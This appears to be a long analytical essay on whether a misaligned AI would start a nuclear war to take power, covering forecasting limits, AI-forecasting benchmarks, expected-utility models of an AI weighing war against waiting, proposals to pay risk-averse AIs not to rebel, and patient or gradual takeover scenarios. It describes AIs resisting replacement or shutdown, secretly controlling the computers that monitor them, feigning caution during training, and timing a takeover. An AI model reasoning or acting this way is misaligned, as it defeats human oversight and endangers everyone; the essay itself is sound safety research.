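In Gartzke's example, two states are dividing $100. Either can refuse a deal and fight, which gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. State A pays $20 to fight, so war is worth $30 to it on average. State B's cost is secret and could be anything up to $50, and A can make only one demand. If all of B's possible costs are equally likely, A does best by demanding $65. B accepts only if war would cost it more than $15, so the chance of war is 30 per cent. A knows that chance but cannot tell whether the opponent it faces will fight. Gartzke's own solution had A set its demand to suit the average opponent, which made war and peace equally likely. Coletta and Gartzke (2003) report in *Testing War in the Error Term* that the 1999 proof contains a mistake, and that correcting it seems to make large samples of cases less useful for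 testing such theories.

Gartzke's argument applies much better to human analysts than to a superhuman planner. He concedes that researchers might be able to predict conflicts if they had the information that states keep to themselves. A planner that had learned B's true cost would know whether B was going to fight. So his argument shows that war is unpredictable to the states involved and to anyone who knows no more than they do, but not to an observer who knows what both sides are hiding. It also assumes that governments are rational and that their guesses are right on average. A government that consistently overestimated its enemies' willingness to back down would be easier to forecast.

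A planner could therefore, in principle, reduce the uncertainty that private information creates, though it is unclear how much of that information it could obtain. Gartzke was explaining how wars begin, but leaders deciding whether to answer one nuclear strike with another are also guessing how much the enemy will tolerate, usually with worse information than they had in peacetime.

### Choices that leaders have not made

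A planner that had read every file in the Kremlin and the White House would still face Schelling's problem of a president who does not yet know what he would do, and there may be no answer to find until he has to decide.

A planner with a good enough model of the president might still be able to work out what the president would do. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives reasons to doubt this. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. A retina responds regularly to a light flashing fewer than nine times a second, but chaotically above about 15 flashes a second. During an epileptic seizure, the uncertainty in a brain's electrical activity doubles in less than about half a second. If ordinary thought worked like that, even a perfect copy of a president's brain would soon stop matching the original.

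The evidence for chaos in ordinary thought is much weaker, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Researchers disagree about whether recordings from normal brains show chaos or just noise, and much human behaviour is predictable long in advance. Nobody has shown that a considered decision, such as whether to order a nuclear strike, depends on chaotic neural activity. But such a decision also depends on which reports arrive, who is awake and who speaks first, all of which a planner would have to predict.

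AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that the best way to predict people may be with rules of thumb about how they tend to behave, much as historical averages predict the weather better than a detailed model after ten days. It also discusses Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that intelligence is less useful over long time horizons. They note that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists have higher measured cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts thinks this shows at most that extra intelligence brings smaller gains in such jobs, since finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult. On that view, a superhuman planner would know more about a leader than any human adviser but could still only estimate probabilities.

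Those probabilities would be easier to use if many people were deciding. Turchin, in *Human unpredictability is overrated*, points out that although nobody can predict an individual suicide, the number of suicides in the United States in a given year is predictable with a small margin of error. He argues that history has patterns scientists can study, and he may well be right. But launch decisions in the nuclear states rest with a handful of people, so individual quirks do not cancel out as they do in a large population.

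### How well AI now forecasts

AI systems have quickly become much better at predicting human affairs. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasters on the same questions. A score of zero means the two did equally well, and a negative score means the AI team did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the AI team's score as −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is so small that chance could easily explain it. Individual people still have a slight edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every AI system.

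Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus analyses up to May, had found professional forecasters ahead of AI in every comparison. It questioned claims that AI had matched the best humans, because most came from tests on past events, whose outcomes the AI may already have seen.

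A separate benchmark called ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional prediction records. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. The institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* treats this as a more serious problem. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake, but its complaints are reasonable. The 2024 forecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their predictions, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams. The benchmark also has few questions about new geopolitical situations, and an earlier AI model's forecasts almost exactly followed the market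 prices it was given.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with an AI forecasting company, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI's tournament wins are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests. But he thinks AI is now close to the best humans at forecasting, mainly because it can do a week of his research in half an hour. That speed would help in a crisis, when a planner might have to read thousands of documents in several languages before the situation changed.

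A planner would need to know what would happen if it did one thing rather than another, and the questions in these tests don't quite cover that. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask what would happen if some other event occurred. The experts it consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best people at such questions. Questions about causes are harder to check, because only one version of history happens. The institute is studying them with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

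Good forecasters also usually start from how often similar events have happened and then adjust, which works poorly when there is no record. Astral Codex Ten notes that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, where history has been a bad guide. No war between nuclear states has ever included a nuclear strike, so forecasters have no record of what follows one. These results therefore support the claim that a planner could forecast the early stages of a crisis better than any government, but give little reason to think it could forecast the later ones.

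### Steering without prediction

A planner may not need to forecast very far if it can correct its course as it goes. A person balancing a broom on one palm cannot predict where it will lean in ten seconds, but can keep it upright by watching it and moving. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, which swings chaotically but can be held upright by rapid vibration. The essay attributes this remark to the mathematician John von Neumann: "What we cannot predict, we shall control." It also objects that many arguments from chaos prove too much, because if the world's unpredictability made effective planning impossible for a superintelligence, it would also do so for people, who plan effectively all the time.

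AI Impacts explains that to steer a chaotic system, a controller has to push on the same things that chaos disturbs, and do so before the errors have grown too large. Suppose again that errors double every two days and that each correction removes half of the error present. If the controller acts every day, the error grows by a factor of about 1.4 between corrections, and each correction then cuts it to about 0.7 of what it was the day before. If the controller acts only every four days, the error quadruples between corrections and is still twice as large after each one. The planner's intelligence matters less here than how quickly it can see what is happening and respond.

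Skilled players also avoid situations in which they would need to predict the unpredictable. *You can't predict a game of pinball* describes how they keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board, and a commenter there replies that control usually looks like this. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, another commenter says that a capable AI would make plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. Both commenters are objecting to the idea that chaos would hold a superintelligence back. Their objections are persuasive, but they also suggest that a capable AI would choose a plan other than nuclear war, which nobody could expect to steer.

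### Finding hidden weapons

A planner might also reduce uncertainty by finding the weapons that governments hide. If it knew where every missile was, it could predict much better which ones would survive to retaliate. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) report on three RAND workshops in 2017 where participants considered whether AI could do this by 2040. One group, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent specialist in AI systems that learn to produce convincing fakes, disagreed. Its members thought machine learning would always be open to deception, so states could fool a system searching for their launchers.

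Geist and Lohn conclude that perceptions of a capability matter as much as the capability itself. A state that believes its enemy can find its weapons may rush to use them or adopt riskier ways of protecting them, even if the belief is wrong. They suggest that a system that almost works could be more dangerous than one that does. They mostly set superintelligence aside, reasoning that a hostile one could destroy humanity in many ways besides nuclear strikes.

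AI has improved enormously since those workshops, but the main obstacles remain, as Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained in a November 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Submarines patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and sound travels through it in complicated ways, mixed with a lot of other noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Missile launchers on land are easier to find because AI can sort through satellite images quickly and greatly reduce the area to search. But their crews can move at night or under cloud, hide in tunnels or set out decoys, and many of these countermeasures are cheap.

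An attacker would also have to succeed against every target at once. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. At 99 per cent for each, the overall chance is 90 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent overall would take 99.9 per cent for each. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so one survivor could be enough to make any victory worthless. If the chances are not independent, the attacker's overall odds could be higher or lower, since a breakthrough in detection might expose every submarine together, or an unexpected countermeasure might hide them all.

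The best argument on the other side is that AI might improve faster than states can adapt, and Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the danger depends on whether it does. If a country got better at processing data it already collects, its rivals might not notice, and so would not know to respond. Winter-Levy thought that physical limits would remain even if AI progressed very fast, and that governments would take a long time to trust and use what it produced. Those limits seem real, but it is hard to be confident about them for a system much more capable than any that exists, and Winter-Levy allows that AI might invent methods nobody has thought of.

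Even with perfect knowledge of where the weapons were, a leader would still have to decide whether to strike. Lalwani doubts that a president would stake the country on an AI system's assurance that it had found all of China's weapons. An AI that needed a particular outcome would also have to predict the president's decision.

### Feedback in a nuclear war

Steering works when the controller can see what is happening, act on it, and try again. A nuclear war would remove all three abilities, probably within hours. Nobody can call a missile back after launch, and Ball expected command networks to fail early. If mistakes about the other side's intentions doubled in size every ten minutes and a reliable message took an hour to get through, each mistake would be 64 times larger before anyone could correct it. Those numbers are only illustrative, but whether steering works depends on how fast mistakes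 grow compared with how long messages take.

An AI might avoid some of this, since it could have its own sensors and would think much faster than any official. But thinking faster would be little help if its messages could not get through, or if the people who received them did not believe them. In Proud Prophet, the hotline worked, but neither side trusted what it heard. If the AI ran in data centres in the countries at war, the explosions that cut off the leaders would also cut off its power and connections.

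No planner could rehearse the event, either. Pilots and surgeons learn by practising, and AI systems master games by playing millions of them. A planner could run millions of simulated wars, but the simulations would rely on its own assumptions about how leaders behave after a nuclear strike, and it would have no real case to check them against. Lalwani made the same point to Rodriguez about a disarming first strike, which no state can test in advance. An AI that was well calibrated on ordinary questions would have reason to trust its predictions less on this one.

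### Where the first premise holds

The argument's first premise is that nobody can control the outcome of a nuclear war and that greater intelligence would not change that. The premise is weakest for nuclear winter. A planner able to collect data could probably learn roughly how much cooling a given attack would cause, and chaos in the weather would add little uncertainty if many cities burned. The premise is moderately strong for hidden information. Better sensing and analysis would reveal some of it, but governments have the means and motive to protect it.

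The case for unpredictability is strongest for the decisions leaders would make once nuclear weapons had exploded, and many of the other uncertainties, above all whether cities would burn, depend on those decisions. Even there, it is safer to claim that nobody could control the outcome than that nobody could estimate its likelihood. A very good forecaster might be right to put the chance that a war would spread to cities at 40 per cent, yet be unable to change it.

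The same abilities would improve the AI's alternatives to war. Persuasion, research and making money give it time to observe results and correct its mistakes, so greater intelligence probably helps more with them than with a nuclear war.

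## Weighing an uncertain war against a goal

A planner that could estimate the odds in a nuclear war but not control its course would still have to decide whether those odds were good enough. Unpredictability alone does not deter an agent that maximises expected utility and is risk-neutral, meaning that it values each extra unit of resources as much as the last. Such an agent considers only the average outcome, however far the possible outcomes lie from it.

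For an AI that weighs its options by expected utility, unpredictability can deter in only three ways. It can lower the average outcome by making a workable one less likely. It can make war less attractive to a risk-averse AI, which values each extra unit of resources less than the last. And since nobody can undo a nuclear war, starting one gives up option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until the AI knows more.

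### An illustrative war

Suppose an AI thinks that a nuclear war would give it a 15 per cent chance of full control of the world's resources, a 25 per cent chance of a crippled position worth a fifth as much, and a 60 per cent chance of nothing, which includes its own destruction. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any estimate of a real war. If full control has a value of 1, the expected value of the war is:

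0.15 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.20

Now suppose the AI could instead have a tenth of the world's resources for certain, perhaps through a deal with governments. A risk-neutral AI prefers the war because 0.20 is more than 0.10, even though the war will most likely leave it with nothing. It would give up the war only for a guaranteed share of more than 20 per cent.

A simple way to represent risk aversion is to make utility the square root of the AI's share of the world's resources. The first 1 per cent then adds as much utility as going from 81 to 100 per cent. For this AI, the war's expected utility is 0.15 × 1 + 0.25 × √0.2, or about 0.26, while the utility of the certain tenth is √0.1, or about 0.32, so it prefers the tenth. It would be indifferent between the war and a certain share of about 7 per cent, which is 0.26 squared.

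The table compares this war with three other prospects that have the same average but are more or less spread out.

| Prospect | Average share | Certain share a risk-neutral AI finds equally good | Certain share the square-root AI finds equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of resources for certain | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| An even chance of 40% or nothing | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| The illustrative war | 20% | 20% | 7% |
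| A one-in-five chance of full control, otherwise nothing | 20% | 20% | 4% |

The square-root AI values a prospect less the wider its spread, but the risk-neutral AI values all four equally. Someone who argues that a war is too unpredictable to be worth starting is therefore assuming something about the AI's attitude to risk, usually without saying so.

Risk aversion also matters only if the AI has a safer option. If its developers are certain to replace it tomorrow, and replacement is worth nothing to it, the AI will prefer the war whether or not it is risk-averse, because the war gives it some chance of a better outcome. Risk aversion also does less to deter the AI if it doubts that a safer offer will be honoured. The square-root AI would choose a promised tenth over the war only if it thought the promise at least 83 per cent likely to be kept, because 0.83 × 0.32 is about 0.26, the value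 it places on the war.

### Losing control and losing foresight

Being unable to control a war affects the AI differently from being unable to predict it. An AI that could control the war would steer it toward the few outcomes in which the chip factories, the power grid and the ports all survive. Lack of control can therefore only lower its chance of a workable outcome.

Uncertainty about a war's outcome can lower or raise the chance that an AI could still reach its goal afterward. Suppose an AI needs at least 30 per cent of the world's industry to survive the war, and expects 40 per cent to survive. If its forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the chance that enough industry survives is about 98 per cent. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the chance falls to 84 per cent, so the added uncertainty counts against war. But if the AI expects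 only 20 per cent of industry to survive, the same increase in uncertainty raises the chance from 2 to 16 per cent, which counts in favor of war.

People who think a nuclear war would almost certainly ruin an AI's prospects should therefore be careful about also arguing that nobody knows what would happen. Near-certain ruin is a good reason not to start the war, and uncertainty weakens that reason. For example, an AI that knew a war would cause a severe nuclear winter would have a stronger reason for restraint than one that knew only that it might.

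The illustrative result also depends heavily on how much the AI values a crippled position, which varies with its goal. An AI that needs the most advanced chips to get anything done might value that position at 0.2 or less. One with a goal that spans thousands of years might see ruined industry mainly as a delay. If it values the position at 0.9, the war's score rises from 0.20 to 0.375, although the war is no easier to predict. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from full control to nothing cuts the original score to 0.10, which leaves the risk-neutral AI indifferent between the war and the certain tenth. Modest changes to these inputs can reverse the decision, and nobody can measure any of them well.

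### Making AIs risk-averse on purpose

A tenth of the world's resources is an enormous amount to give up for peace. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs so that a tiny fraction of that would be enough. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

A misaligned AI may have little to lose by rebelling. If it cooperates, its developers will probably find its goals objectionable and retrain it or shut it down, so even a poor chance of successful rebellion looks attractive. Developers could change this by paying the AI for its work and letting it spend the money as it liked within limits. But a risk-neutral AI with a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe to cooperate. Nobody would give it that much, and the AI would have no reason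 to believe anyone who promised to.

In Forethought's sense, an AI is risk-averse in resources if money, computing power and other resources have diminishing marginal utility for it. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. Even an AI that cares only about paper clips can be risk-averse in this sense, if the way it values them makes it cautious with the resources it would use to make them.

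Forethought recommends a particular form of risk aversion, called constant absolute risk aversion, in which the utility of wealth w is:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α sets how risk-averse it is. In Forethought's main example, α is 0.01, so $100 gives a utility of about 0.63 and $500 gives about 0.99. No amount of wealth gives more than 1, so this AI would value having the whole universe only slightly more than having $500.

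In the rebellion example, the AI thinks that rebelling has a 50 per cent chance of winning it vast wealth and a 50 per cent chance of leaving it with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay it as promised and a 49 per cent chance that they will pay nothing. Rebellion has an expected utility of 0.5. Cooperation has an expected utility of 0.51 × u(w), so the AI cooperates if the payment is large enough to make that more than 0.5. The answer is about $394. In general, if p is the chance of payment and q the chance of a successful rebellion, and the prize for rebelling is very large, the payment must exceed:

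(1/α) × ln[p / (p − q)]

The formula no longer includes the size of the prize, and the payment needed depends on how far p exceeds q. If the AI were 90 per cent sure of payment and gave rebellion a 50 per cent chance, $81 would be enough. If it gave rebellion an 89 per cent chance, it would need about $450. A total of $394 is about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future income at 10 per cent a year. An AI ten thousand times less risk-averse, with α at 0.000001, would want about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks it could still be affordable to pay a very capable system that much.

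Under the same function, a fifth of the world's resources is so far beyond $500 that the crippled position in the illustrative war is worth as much to this AI as full control. The war is then a 40 per cent chance of nearly maximum utility, and the AI prefers peace only if it thinks payment is more than 40 per cent likely. If it puts the chance of payment at 51 per cent, about $153 is enough. An AI this risk-averse would care only about the chance of ending up with nothing, so uncertainty about its survival, such as whether the power stays on, matters much more to it than uncertainty about how much of the world is left.

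The idea is older than Forethought's paper. Carl Shulman's *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* built on instrumental convergence. Anna Salamon presented their joint work in a talk, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*. The talk opens with a young AI that is stuck in a box and thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of escaping. By Forethought's formula, that AI would stay in the box for about $220 if its α were 0.01 and it were 90 per cent sure of being paid.

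### Where the payments stop working

The formula has no solution if the AI thinks a rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as the payment is to arrive. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs may be that confident, but argues that weaker AIs will come first, including the same AI earlier in its training. A weaker AI would have to consider that its training might fail, that someone might be watching it, or that an apparent chance to take over might be a test. Developers could pay such AIs to reveal their true goals and to help make later systems safe.

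The threshold can be very high if the AI trusts its employer. Thornley calculates that an AI with a secure salary worth $800 today has a utility of 0.9997, so it would attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97 per cent.

Forethought wrote about takeover in general, and the limit is less of a problem for nuclear war. It is hard to see how an AI could be 99 per cent sure of a workable outcome when it could only estimate how leaders would respond to the first nuclear explosion. An AI confident enough to ignore its salary would more likely be confident in some other plan that let it correct mistakes along the way. Risk-averse AIs might therefore avoid nuclear war long after they had become dangerous in other ways.

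### Objections to the proposal

The most serious objection is that training may not produce the intended caution. Developers can offer an AI real gambles over a few hundred dollars, but an AI that is careful with small sums may not be careful when it could gain control of the world. Forethought admits this, and suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and then testing with prizes up to $100,000. It also reports early experiments by Zhang and colleagues, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to very high ones. But the choices at the highest stakes were hypothetical, and a real opportunity would be very different.

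An AI with ambitious goals might also realise that it is in training and pretend to be cautious until it is free to act. Forethought thinks risk aversion is simple enough to instil before an AI could plan such a deception. That is plausible, but it is a guess about the order in which AIs acquire traits in training, and nobody can yet check it for AIs capable enough to pose this danger.

Cooperation is also a gamble. An AI that wants paper clips to exist for centuries knows that human decisions will affect how many there are, and taking over would remove that uncertainty. Forethought shows that this gives a risk-averse AI only a weak reason to rebel. In a version of the rebellion example where success yields 1,000 paper clips, the AI needs a payment worth about 393 paper clips to cooperate, and any amount of uncertainty about the future raises that by less than a quarter of a clip. Uncertainty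 makes both options worse, because a failed rebellion leaves the AI exposed to it with no payment to soften it.

A critic put a different version of this to Thornley, arguing that over a long enough period, the risk that the developers will stop paying, by mistake or on purpose, could exceed the one-off risk of an escape attempt. Thornley replied that an AI this risk-averse is in effect short-sighted. If its developers pay it $10 a day, it will very probably collect its next $400 before anything goes wrong, and it cares about little beyond that. The reply works for the extreme risk aversion in the example, but less well for milder kinds. The square-root AI would care a great deal about what happened after its next few weeks of pay.

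Strong risk aversion also has drawbacks. An AI that already has $500 is at 99.3 per cent of its maximum possible utility, so Thornley concedes that it would not accept even a 0.7 per cent risk of losing that payment to do better work. Forethought warns that an AI with a much higher α might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to a 51 per cent chance of earning $394.

More worryingly, fear of the worst outcomes does not always make an AI more peaceful. Forethought describes an AI that cares only about human welfare and is risk-averse about it, and that might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out even a tiny chance of a worse fate. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unrestricted goal of promoting welfare. Even an extremely risk-averse AI could choose mass destruction, including nuclear war, if it saw something worse in the alternative.

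A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether the training would remove the warning shots, because the AI would rebel only when nobody could stop it. Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI that reveals its misalignment for a payment gives a similar warning without the damage. People may take a confession less seriously than a failed attack, but a confession is clearly the better warning when the attack would be an attempt to start a nuclear war.

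### Keeping the choice open

Both a risk-averse AI and a risk-neutral one have a reason to delay, because an AI that waits can usually still start a war next year, but one that starts a war now cannot undo it and try something else. Starting a war now therefore has to be better than waiting with the option still open, which is a harder test than being better than permanent peace.

The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose a peaceful plan has an even chance of gaining the AI 30 per cent of the world's resources and otherwise gains it nothing. Its average value is 0.15, so a risk-neutral AI that had to choose once and for all would prefer the illustrative war at 0.20. But if the AI will find out within a year whether the plan has worked, it can try the plan first and start the war only if the plan fails. The value of trying first is:

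0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25

The AI should wait, even though the peaceful plan is worse than war in a direct comparison. Waiting is worth 0.10 more than committing to the plan for good, and this difference is the option value of being able to go to war later. This argument does not depend on risk aversion, so it applies to the agents that are hardest to deter.

Option value does not rule out the war, however. In this example the AI waits a year and then starts the war half the time. It would put the war off indefinitely only if it always had another promising plan to try or expected its peaceful prospects to keep improving. The second condition is fairly plausible, since greater intelligence probably helps peaceful plans more than it helps a war. The value of waiting also depends on the AI still being able to act later. If there were more than a 20 per cent chance that the AI would lose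 everything during the year, for example because its developers replaced it, waiting would be worth less than 0.20 and starting the war immediately would be the better choice.

An AI can also have reason to wait if it could learn more about the war itself. Suppose the war in the example is worth either 0.38 or 0.02, depending on something the AI could find out, such as how much soot burning cities produce. If the two values are equally likely, the average is still 0.20. An AI with a guaranteed alternative worth 0.10 would gain by finding out first. It would start the war if the value were 0.38 and take the alternative if it were 0.02, for an average of 0.24.

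The AI gains by waiting only if it expects to learn something that could change its choice. It could reduce its uncertainty about the fuel in cities, but mostly not its uncertainty about what a president will do after the first explosion. The argument from unpredictability relies most on uncertainty that no amount of thought could remove, which gives a risk-neutral AI no reason to wait for better information and deters it only by lowering the chance of success.

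War also closes off opportunities unrelated to learning about war. A world with working universities, chip factories and trade gives an AI more ways to pursue almost any goal, including ways it has not yet thought of. If the AI counts only the options it knows about, war will look better than it is. Nobody can say how much the undiscovered options are worth, but an AI that was rapidly becoming more capable would have particular reason to expect to find some.

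### When the odds themselves are unknown

All of these calculations give the AI definite probabilities, but no historical record supplies them for a war between nuclear states. Economists distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. Many people prefer risk to ambiguity, and some versions of the argument that an AI would avoid nuclear war seem to assume that the AI would share this preference.

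Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who worked on nuclear war plans, described the classic example of aversion to unknown odds in 1961. A container holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball than a black one, which makes sense if they think fewer than 30 are black. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if they think more than 30 are black. No single estimate justifies both choices, so people seem to be avoiding whichever bet has unknown odds.

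An agent that maximises expected utility averages over the possible odds and treats the average like any other probability. Suppose the AI thinks the chance of full control in the illustrative war could be anywhere from 2 to 28 per cent, with every figure equally likely, while the chance of a crippled position stays at 25 per cent. The average chance of full control is still 15 per cent, so the war still scores 0.20 for the risk-neutral AI and 0.26 for the square-root AI. Even ordinary risk aversion gives the AI no reason to mind that the odds are vague.

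An AI would have to follow some other rule to be deterred by vague odds. One such rule is to work out an option's expected value under each set of odds the AI considers possible and judge the option by the lowest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its standard mathematical form in 1989. The value of the illustrative war ranges from 0.07, if the chance of full control is 2 per cent, to 0.33, if it is 28 per cent. An AI that followed the rule would value the war at 0.07 and take the certain tenth instead, even if it were otherwise risk-neutral.

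But the worst-case rule also applies to the alternatives to war, and a slow takeover by persuasion or wealth has no track record either. Suppose the peaceful plan would gain the AI 30 per cent of resources, but its chance of success could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. Its worst-case value is then 0.03, lower than the war's 0.07, so the cautious AI would choose war. The rule favours peace only if peace has the better worst case, and even a familiar danger, such as near-certain replacement by the AI's developers, might make peace look worse still. In practice the peaceful plan may have the advantage, because the AI can try it on a small scale and use the results to narrow the range before committing much.

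A cruder rule is to ignore probabilities and compare only the worst outcome of each option. A war could leave the AI with nothing, so the rule favours a guaranteed tenth over war. But no real promise is certain, and any peaceful plan could also leave the AI with nothing, so the two options tie. The rule could even favour war if the AI thinks that some outcomes are worse than nothing, such as developers retraining it to work against its present goal.

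There is little reason to expect a very capable AI to follow either rule strictly. Both can make it reject a plan that is better on almost every estimate because of a single pessimistic one, so an AI that reflected on its choices might abandon them. Present systems learn from human writing and may pick up some human dislike of unknown odds, though this would need to be measured. Forethought raises the opposite concern, that training with clear odds might produce an AI that is careful at a roulette table but not when it considers rebellion, where the odds are unclear. It therefore suggests also paying AIs during their ordinary training, on tasks where they have to judge the odds for themselves, with payments that rise more steeply as the AI's total grows. Under this payment rule, the most rewarding behaviour is what a risk-averse agent would choose, so developers would not need to know what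 probabilities the AI had in mind.

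## Comparing war with waiting, bargaining and gradual gains

The argument's third premise is that an AI has less risky routes to power than a nuclear war. It could wait while people build the machines it needs, gain influence as companies and governments hand their work to AI, or make a deal with people. Each of these routes can fail, and an AI would have to compare the risk of failure with the dangers of a war.

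### Waiting while people build

Carl Shulman, an early proponent of making AIs risk-averse, described a patient takeover in a 2023 podcast interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In his scenario, misaligned AIs have secretly gained control of the computers that people use to train and monitor them. The reports from those computers look good, so people think they have made AI safe. They keep building chip factories, data centres and robots, and rival governments, afraid of falling behind, let AI run more of their armed forces. Eventually a government's largely automated army disobeys an order.

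If the AI avoids war, people build its industry for it, whereas a nuclear war could destroy that industry. Shulman thinks a misaligned AI would be most vulnerable early on, when it depends on a few large data centres that governments can find and destroy, so it would have a reason to stay quiet. It would have less to lose in a war if it could rebuild industry without people, which he thinks a very advanced AI might be able to do.

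The plan fails if people discover it. Shulman told Patel that the AIs' position would be "astonishingly difficult" while people controlled the training. Training rewards the answers that people rate highest, and those could include answers that expose the plot. Researchers could ask an AI to suggest experiments that would reveal its hidden motives, then reward it for the ones that worked. Human conspirators have never had to keep giving the authorities their best advice on how to catch them. This is a large part of why Shulman put the chance of a forcible takeover at only one in four or one in five.

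Other AIs could also spoil a plan to wait. Shulman expects AIs with different goals to compete over when to act, and one that expects a newer model to replace it may act early even if it will probably fail. If it did fail, people would search much harder for the others.

### Gaining power gradually

An AI might gain power without plotting to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. They think economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because both need people's work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to workers' pay, and consumers, most of whom live on wages, account for about 70 per cent of spending.

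AI could weaken that dependence. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains on rivals that do not. It can copy an AI for the cost of the computing power, without paying a minimum wage or payroll tax, while a human expert needs years of training. Once people expect machines to take over a job, they have less reason to learn it, so fewer can compete with the machines. As wages shrink, consumers have less influence over what companies produce. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to voters, and the companies earning those profits can spend some of them on changing policy and public opinion.

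In the mildest outcome, the world is rich and people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worst, AI outbids people for land and energy, and many can no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think people might not notice the milder outcome, because economic growth would look excellent throughout.

Their paper notes that labour's share of American output has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, through several waves of automation, which counts against their view. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complicated work, whereas AI may do that work too. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they share the assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped for long, AI might be left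 with only part of the economy.

Gradual gains strongly appeal to a misaligned AI because it need not do anything that would get it caught. But the influence goes to AI systems in general, and most of them may have other goals or do what their owners want. Suppose a particular AI expects to end up with 8 per cent of the world's resources. The square-root AI from the earlier example would accept that, since it values the illustrative war the same as a guaranteed share of about 7 per cent. A risk-neutral AI would want more than 20 per cent, so gradual gains might not satisfy the kind of AI that is hardest to deter.

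### What a delay costs

Both of these routes take years, and people could discover, retrain, replace or shut down the AI in any of them. Suppose an AI expects that waiting five years would give it a 60 per cent chance of full control and otherwise nothing. To get that chance it has to last the five years. With a yearly risk of waiting of 10 per cent, the plan is worth:

0.60 × 0.9⁵ = 0.354

With a yearly risk of 20 per cent, it is worth:

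0.60 × 0.8⁵ = 0.197

The illustrative war scored 0.20, so a risk-neutral AI would wait if the yearly risk were 10 per cent and would be nearly indifferent at 20 per cent. The break-even point is 19.7 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, an AI could wait a little over ten years for the same 60 per cent chance before war became the better bet.

Risk aversion makes an AI prefer a safe share, but the patient plan does not offer one, because it ends in full control or nothing. War has some chance of leaving the AI with a crippled position, which a cautious AI values quite highly. The war's expected utility for the square-root AI is about 0.26, so the AI would abandon the patient plan once the yearly risk passed about 15 per cent.

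An AI's odds would probably improve while it waited, so it would also have to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose its chance of a successful peaceful takeover is 20 per cent today and rises by 10 percentage points a year. If the yearly risk of losing its opportunity is 20 per cent, it does best to act after two or three years, when its chance of success is 40 to 50 per cent. If the yearly risk is 10 per cent, it does best to wait seven or eight years, until its chance of success is at least 90 per cent. Closer supervision would catch more misaligned AIs, but it would also push the others to act sooner and less well prepared.

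Retraining could end the AI's plan without shutting the AI down. Once a system performs well in training regardless of its secret goal, training no longer pushes that goal in any direction, but the goal could still drift as developers change the system for other reasons. An AI that learned to protect its goal before it was able to take over would have little reason to hurry. If the ability to take over came first, the earliest attempt might come from a system that was superhuman at some tasks but worse than people at many others.

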